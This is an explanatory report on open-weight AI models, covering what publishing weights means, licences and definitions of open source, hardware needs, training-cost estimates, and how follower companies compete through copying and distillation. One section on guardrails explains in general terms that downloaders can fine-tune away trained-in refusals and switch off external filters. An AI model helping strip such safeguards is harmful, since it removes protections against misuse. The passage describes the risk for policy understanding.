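# Open release of near-frontier AI models: training costs, release decisions and the coordination problem

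## What it means to publish a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights that anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls, such as a website or an app. As of December 2026, the most capable models, known as the frontier, are closed. The best open-weight models are near-frontier, meaning that they match what closed models could do some months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap at about three months.

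A developer that publishes the weights of a near-frontier model lets researchers, companies and governments run, study and change the model themselves. The developer can then no longer stop anyone from using it. Each developer makes this decision alone, although the decision affects everyone.

### What training produces

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which are random at the start. Training software runs a passage through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages adjust the weights in a similar way, using worked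 examples and scored attempts at tasks, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or writes software. The weights stay fixed once the developer stops training.

In practice, a model's weights are a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's own description (*Kimi K3*). The programmer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The files contain only numbers, with no readable rules or list of facts, but apart from hardware and some free software, they are all a person needs to run the whole model. People can copy the model by downloading these files, however much it cost to train.

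Software is the easy part of using published weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that vLLM, a free program for running large models, supported K3 on the day the weights came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced the same for SGLang, another free program that runs the model, and Miles, a free program that trains it further.

### What a downloader can do

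A company that hosts a model sees users' requests and can refuse them. It can also change the model overnight or close a user's account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on a machine they choose, and no request has to leave that machine. A hospital or a bank may want the weights for this reason alone. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its Ergo model in December because customers wanted control. Small models can also run offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone.

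A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust its weights for a new task, language or style. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), gives the example of Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The display maker BOE likewise built a model for factory use on a Chinese open-weight model. Amazon, which sells a competing service, rightly warns that customers who train an open-weight model further without its original data risk damaging basic abilities such as following instructions.

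Finally, anyone who downloads a model can share it, with or without changes. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that by March 2026, users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, had posted more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. So one release leads to many models, most of them made without the original developer's involvement.

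### Degrees of access

Between secrecy and full openness there are several stopping points. The table sets them out from least to most open.

| Degree of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted service | Answers to their requests | Monitor use, filter requests, change the model, close accounts, shut it down |
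| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version on the provider's computers | All of the above, and inspect the customer's training examples |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Set licence terms and publish newer versions |
| Weights with data and code | The model and the means to study or repeat its training | Set licence terms and publish newer versions |

In practice, some arrangements fall between these categories. Some developers limit a hosted service to approved customers, or give weights only to people who apply for them. Amazon's Nova Forge goes further than most hosted fine-tuning services by letting customers start from partly trained versions of a closed model and mix their own data with Amazon's.

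The largest step in the table is making the weights downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the line between closed and open-weight models here, because everything a developer can do about misuse after release depends on holding the only copy. Releasing the data and code as well helps outsiders understand the model and check claims about it, but the developer loses little additional control.

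### Why "open weight" is not "open source"

News reports often call models such as K3 "open source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and can get the human-readable code they need to do so. Weights alone don't meet that standard, because they let people use and modify a model but reveal very little about how the developer made it.

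The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also publishes a definition for AI. Besides an acceptable licence, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and information about the training data. Developers must share the data they can legally share, say where to obtain data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail whatever they cannot pass on, such as medical records. Some critics want developers to release all of the data. The Initiative answers that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since the law often lets developers train on material they may not republish.

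Few prominent models pass even the milder test. Volunteers who tested models against the definition found that OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla later examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the definition requires. One national-scale exception is a Swiss public consortium, which released its model's weights, data and training code together.

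K3 is typical of the rest. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists its training data as undisclosed. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with always writing "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials. Chinese usage is looser. People's Daily explains that the Chinese word for "open source", when applied to models, mostly means open weights.

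### Two kinds of guardrails

To limit misuse, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and this refusal behavior is part of the weights. For a hosted model, they also add safeguards that are separate from the weights: filters on inputs and outputs, staff and software that look for suspicious patterns of use, and rules for closing accounts.

The download includes only one kind of safeguard, the refusals trained into the model. The filters and monitoring run on the host's computers, so a person who runs the model at home goes without them unless they choose to rebuild them. NVIDIA tells users of K3 that they are responsible for adding guardrails before deployment. A careful company will add them, but someone with bad intentions won't.

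Fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into a model's weights. A developer trains a model to refuse by adjusting its weights on examples of refusals, and anyone who downloads the weights can adjust them again using examples of compliance. Zhang lists this among the things a malicious user can do in private, along with switching off external filters and training in harmful abilities that the original model lacked. This also makes pre-release tests less informative if they cover only the model with its refusals intact, because modified versions will soon exist.

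### Why publication is irreversible

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. It can delete its own download page, but anyone with a copy can post it again. It also cannot fix a fault in every copy. If users find a way around a hosted model's refusals, the developer can quickly patch the service for everyone. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, and those exploiting the fault have the least reason to do so. The licence still applies, but the developer can enforce it mainly against companies that a court can find.

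Many users want this permanence. A business that builds on downloaded weights knows its supplier can't withdraw the model, raise the price of that copy or change how it behaves. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same model.

A developer that keeps a model closed today can still publish it next year, but nobody can undo a release that turns out to be too early. Waiting does have a downside, since people who would have put the model to good use go without it in the meantime.

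### What it takes to run a large open-weight model

Anyone can download K3, but not everyone can run it. To run it at a useful speed, an operator has to hold all of its weights in the memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Moonshot stores most of the 2.8 trillion weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size they would all take up 1.4 terabytes, and the published files are somewhat larger at 1.56. For each token, K3 uses only 104 billion weights: 16 of its 896 blocks of weights, known as experts, plus some shared parts. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

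A standard AI server has eight GPUs. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips hold 1,536 gigabytes, about 24 gigabytes too little for K3's weights alone, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by the hosting company Umans AI. K3 therefore needs at least sixteen B200s. The newer B300 has more memory, and vLLM reports that the model "can barely fit" on one eight-GPU B300 server. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, tested that setup with recorded sessions of long programming work. It ran well, but throughput stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions because the leftover memory filled up. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron, a company that rents them out, but that advice is for serving many users. A small group can manage with one suitable server.

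Smaller models need less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on devices with 16 gigabytes, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). A good laptop can therefore run gpt-oss-20b.

Most people who use a model of K3's size therefore go through a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights on its own machines and charges by the token. On release day Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Hosts also help the developer by adding computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.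 Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own machines.

Hosts also restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. They can filter requests and close accounts, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that nearly every cloud company exceeds the licence's $20 million threshold, so Moonshot must negotiate a contract with each of them. These controls don't apply to a person who runs the files directly on a large enough server, whether rented or owned.

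### Who publishes powerful models

OpenAI hesitated over publishing its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but the current run of releases began with Meta. It released LLaMA, including the weights, on 24 February 2023, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*. Llama 2 followed that year, then Mixtral from the French company Mistral in December, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), but they soon stopped depending on it. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o with its V3 model in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The shock to investors caused Nvidia to suffer the largest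 one-day loss of value in the history of the US stock market. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing weights, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, when K3 ranked third among all models, open or closed, on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026. Moonshot leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. Chen and colleagues also name DeepSeek's V4 Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro among the recent releases, and Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Meituan are active too. Amazon became the leading American publisher on 1 December with Ergo, which it compared with rivals including Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Meta and Nvidia have also published smaller models,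 Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*).

Because many strong models are already public, developers and regulators often judge a new release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Marginal risk depends heavily on which models and tools it is measured against, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on that baseline.

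## What it costs to train a near-frontier model

Anyone can download Moonshot's K3 for free, but the cost of training limits how many developers can publish a near-frontier model. For the strongest open-weight models of 2026, the computing for the final training run, which produces the released model, probably costs tens of millions of dollars. The research leading up to that run usually costs several times as much, and salaries are extra. Developers rarely publish these amounts, so outsiders estimate them, starting from the amount of arithmetic that training takes.

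### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

**Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens**

Training takes about 6 operations per active weight for each token. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The software then works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

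A model's active weights are the ones it uses for a given token. In a model divided into experts, like K3, they are a small part of the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, lists 1.6 trillion weights for the larger model, V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active. Training V4-Pro therefore took about 3% of the arithmetic it would have taken if the model used every weight for every token.

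The rule omits some computation, mainly in attention, the step where the model compares each token with the ones before it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that doubling the length of a text quadruples this computation in the standard form of attention. The rule therefore underestimates the computation needed to train on very long documents. Developers can limit the extra computation. DeepSeek began training V4 on passages of about 4,000 tokens and gradually increased the length to a million. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers, the successive stages of its calculation, use a form of attention that takes less computation.

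### From arithmetic to dollars

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, so the next step is to work out how many GPU-hours the arithmetic takes. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, has a standard way of doing this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

**Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

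The peak is the chip's maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, usually well under half because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying by 3,600 converts the speed from operations per second to operations per hour.

Some laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. Suppose a developer does a training run of this size on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and that utilisation is 30% and a GPU-hour costs $2.

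- Each chip does 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.
- The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (1.07 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 94 million GPU-hours.
- At $2 each, those hours cost about $190 million.

With 50,000 such chips, the developer would finish in about 78 days.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the two assumptions, utilisation and price. Denain and Wu put utilisation mostly between 15% and 35% for this kind of training, and the price mostly between $1.50 and $3. The table shows the cost of the same run across those ranges.

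| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 30% | 94 million | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

The most expensive case costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest. Doubling the price or halving the utilisation doubles the bill. Good engineering can therefore save a lot of money, but engineers have to balance speed against stability. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the South Korean model's developers accepted about 5% slower training in exchange for stability. When V4's error jumped suddenly during training, DeepSeek's software went back a short way and continued for a while in a safer mode that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek needed this mode so rarely that it added little to the total.

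Training cost also depends on numerical precision, because many chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If utilisation stayed at 30%, the example would then cost about $122 million.

Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, raises costs. The model spends most of this stage writing out its attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation during this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation costs three times as much as it does at 30%.

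Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which offers a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI, which records the remark, estimates from benchmark scores that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, that comes to $67 million. The two figures agree to within a factor of two or so, which is about as close as anyone can expect from inputs like these.

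### Three recent open-weight models

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With 49 billion active weights, the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the example's compute. On the same assumptions, training would take 9.1 million GPU-hours and cost $18 million. Varying utilisation and price as in the table gives a range of about $12 million to $55 million. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active weights and 32 trillion tokens, would cost about $5 million to train.

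DeepSeek's account of this training omits the chip type and GPU-hours, so the estimate assumes a chip like the H800. A faster chip would need fewer hours but would probably cost more per hour, so the total might not change much. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning, so a near-frontier model may need less than $20 million of computing for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

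That figure excludes everything after pre-training. DeepSeek then trained a specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to reproduce what all the specialists could do. These stages use the chips less efficiently, so they account for a larger share of the cost than of the arithmetic.

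With 104 billion active weights, K3 costs more than twice as much per token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, which summarises Moonshot's 47-page report, doesn't give the number of training tokens, but by the formula, each trillion tokens would take about 585,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, K3's pre-training cost about $39 million. After pre-training, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models and combined their abilities in the final one. Across training and testing, it also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are temporary, isolated computers where a model can practise tasks.

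A.X K2, the South Korean model, has 33 billion active weights and is part of a government programme to build domestic AI. Its developers planned pre-training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours. Because they published these figures, the first formula isn't needed. The B200 is newer and faster than the H800 and costs more to rent, but even at $5 per GPU-hour, pre-training would cost only $4.3 million.

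### Why the final run understates the bill

A developer doesn't know in advance which training methods will work. Before the final run, it tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases. Skipping this work is risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the experiments before a long run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." The article gives Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a possible example of that risk. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked the improved methods that other developers had found through experiments.

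Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending goes on this earlier work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the compute used in each final run. They converted these estimates to dollars with the formula above, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price. They matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, because developers pay for computing some months before a release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

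| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Amount spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their research computing on something other than the models they released. The exact share each spent on released models is much less certain. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports about its finances and an assumption about how quickly it writes off its chips. Z.ai's total includes only what it paid outside providers, so its true share is probably lower. MiniMax's share depends on the cost of the final run for its video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is too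 low because the total still includes video research.

These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently. During experiments, researchers have to wait between tests, fix errors and restart failed jobs.

Suppose the $190 million run in the example were a company's only final run of the year. If that run made up the same share of the company's research computing spending as final runs did at OpenAI, the company would have spent about $2 billion on research computing in total. The total would be $1.5 billion with Z.ai's share and about $830 million with MiniMax's.

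Denain and Wu compared all of a company's final runs over a year with all of its research computing, so none of these totals is the cost of developing one model. An experiment may lead nowhere, or it may help with this year's language model, next year's and a video generator, with no obvious way to divide its cost among them. A company could also release a second model from the same research. Final runs would then make up a larger share of its total, even though it had spent no less on experiments.

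Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for others. Moonshot's K3 uses the attention compression method from DeepSeek's V2 and builds on V3's method of assigning tokens to experts. Some developers also train on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. If copying and distillation save much research, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

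The cost of final runs can fall while total spending rises. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. New methods for training models to reason then made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of later training. But finding and refining those methods took many experiments, and OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

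Staff are the other large expense. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting both experiments and final runs. Research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. Staff therefore added between 40% and nearly 100% to the cost of computing. These proportions may be different now, because the four models are old and spending on chips has grown enormously since.

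### The $5.6 million and $4.6 million figures

Two Chinese models became famous for their low training costs. DeepSeek's V3 reportedly cost $5.6 million to train, and a source told CNBC that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported both figures and compared them with the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars spent by companies such as OpenAI.

Both figures are plausible as the price of a final run. Moonshot built K2 Thinking on its earlier model K2, which has 32 billion active weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). For K2, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour or $4.6 million at $1.65. For V3, $5.6 million would pay for 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. At 30% utilisation, that is enough to train a model with V3's 37 billion active weights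 on about 13 trillion tokens, with nothing left for experiments, failed runs or salaries.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told Reddit users that the reported $4.6 million cost of training Kimi K2 was not an official number. He said the cost was hard to work out because "a major part is research and experiments". Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reported his answer and the company's statement that it trains on H800 chips.

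The V3 figure also leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1. Comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's yearly spending is misleading, because the $5.6 million covers a single run and OpenAI's spending covers a whole research programme. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of one final run at OpenAI. American developers' runs still cost much more on that basis, but the gap is smaller than the headlines suggested.

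Competitors can learn something useful from the low figures. Once a developer has published its methods, others can repeat its final training run without paying for all the experiments that led to it, so their costs may be closer to the headline figure than the original developer's were. They still need enough chips and skilled engineers.

### How the cost has grown

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They counted hardware depreciation and electricity. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. When they used rental prices instead, growth was similar at 2.6-fold a year, but the costs were about twice as high.

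Training compute has grown faster than cost because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. The compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As of September 2026, the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, whether xAI rented or owned the chips.

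For Grok 4, the formula gives a cost of about $940 million, assuming 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million is based instead on an estimated 246 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800. Its estimates of FLOP and GPU-hours can both be right only if xAI reached 57% utilisation or did part of the training at lower precision. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be well above or below $490 million.

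The most expensive known training run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, the record holder in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *The price of the frontier*. That is about a doubling every year, slightly slower than the earlier trend. The actual record may well be higher, because the chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI can estimate, and developers of the leading closed models disclose little. They can afford larger runs. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that goes on serving customers.

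The largest run is also a poor guide to what a near-frontier model requires. V4-Pro was trained with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Even among closed models, the best have often not been those trained with the most compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew much faster.

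Near-frontier models have become more expensive to train, even though better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability. The estimate of $18 million for V4-Pro is about three times what V3 reportedly cost a year and a half earlier. In its report on K3, Moonshot claims about 2.5 times as much progress per unit of compute as with K2, which would let it match K2 with about 40% of the original compute. But a model that only matched K2 would no longer be near the frontier, and Moonshot instead trained one with more than three times as many active weights.

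## Who can afford near-frontier training, and why some give the result away

A developer probably needs $80 million to $400 million of computing, plus salaries, to release one near-frontier model a year. The low figure assumes a final run as cheap as the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the high figure assumes a run like K3's. Both assume that final runs take up the same share of research spending as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. Many companies have that much money, but far fewer also have enough advanced chips and a team that has trained large models before. As of December 2026, about fifteen organisations seem to have all three.

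### The developers and their budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have budgets far above this minimum. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends $39 million, the estimated cost of pre-training K3, about every nine hours. Much of that money goes on serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in training budgets. But Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed, as Krywko notes.

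Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could also pay for a near-frontier model many times over, but they may lack experience. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said American companies new to open releases were discovering how hard it is to train models that people actually use. He and his co-host, Florian Brand, put no American company in their top group of open-weight developers. They thought one might join by late November, most likely Nvidia or one of two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection. Amazon, which was not on that shortlist, has since taken the lead among American companies with Ergo, so a rich company can evidently catch up without much warning.

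The largest group is Chinese. Epoch AI names DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable companies. Tencent, Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also train large models. As of August 2026, Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026*, a Bank of Finland bulletin.

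China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI estimates. Their AI revenue comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and extra sales of cloud services and advertising. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, when its recurring revenue had just passed $200 million a year, Fortune (2026) reported. The round would cover five years of research computing at $400 million a year, although Moonshot also has to serve customers and its next models will probably cost more. For now, investors probably pay for more of its training than customers do.

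Chips are a tighter limit than money. Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia, and US export controls keep its best chips out of China, so some developers smuggle them in or use them in other countries. Lambert thinks this supply grew massively in the six to nine months before K3. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for large-scale Chinese use of such chips abroad. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap. Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Chinese-made processors, which one analyst told Fortune (2026) would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began in 2022.

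Smaller developers elsewhere have so far remained somewhat behind. Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, in July. It has about a trillion weights, and Lambert called its scores decent but short of the frontier. Reflection had yet to publish anything, while two other American start-ups, Poolside and Arcee, were releasing models regularly. The French company Mistral has a longer record of releases and published Mistral Large 4 this year. Public and academic projects have much smaller budgets. The planned pre-training of South Korea's A.X K2 would cost only a few million dollars. Lambert and Brand's top group did not include A.X K2, the Swiss consortium's model or AI2's OLMo.

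### How followers pay less than leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing can compete. Some have even less, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because if an invention halves everyone's training costs, the leader can still train with ten times as much computing.

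Chinese developers have invented important methods. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that uses less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing, and other developers adopted both. A shortage of chips may encourage invention, because a leader has more to lose from trying a risky method in a very expensive run. But testing ideas also takes computing, and some methods save more of it as models get larger. The leaders can also outbid their rivals for staff. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed many of the largest advances, including modern language models and models that reason step by step. Epoch AI concludes that the leaders probably have the advantage in invention.

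However, low pay reduces a follower's costs, because staff are one of the largest expenses in developing a model. Lambert suspects that Chinese developers also get more out of each dollar, although he isn't sure why. Brand notes that their research teams are small, concentrate on a single model and have few customers to support. Z.ai may also have found a way to make do with a smaller model. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion.

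Other developers can reproduce an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. It helps to know that a problem has a solution, because a company can then commit its researchers to it.

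A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Followers that copy also still do their own research. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research computing on experiments. Leaders also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models and methods.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably helps followers the most. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its R1 model and published their scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

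| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

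The largest Qwen model came within ten percentage points of R1 on every test, but the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on two of them. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several times over on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. These estimates differ too much for either to represent ability in general, but broader comparisons also suggest a severalfold saving. AI2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so it probably accounts for less than the sixfold saving.

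Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, roughly 0.01% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI judges that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed by three quarters, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have only 40% of what it needed. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, and leaders can withhold their best models from the public.

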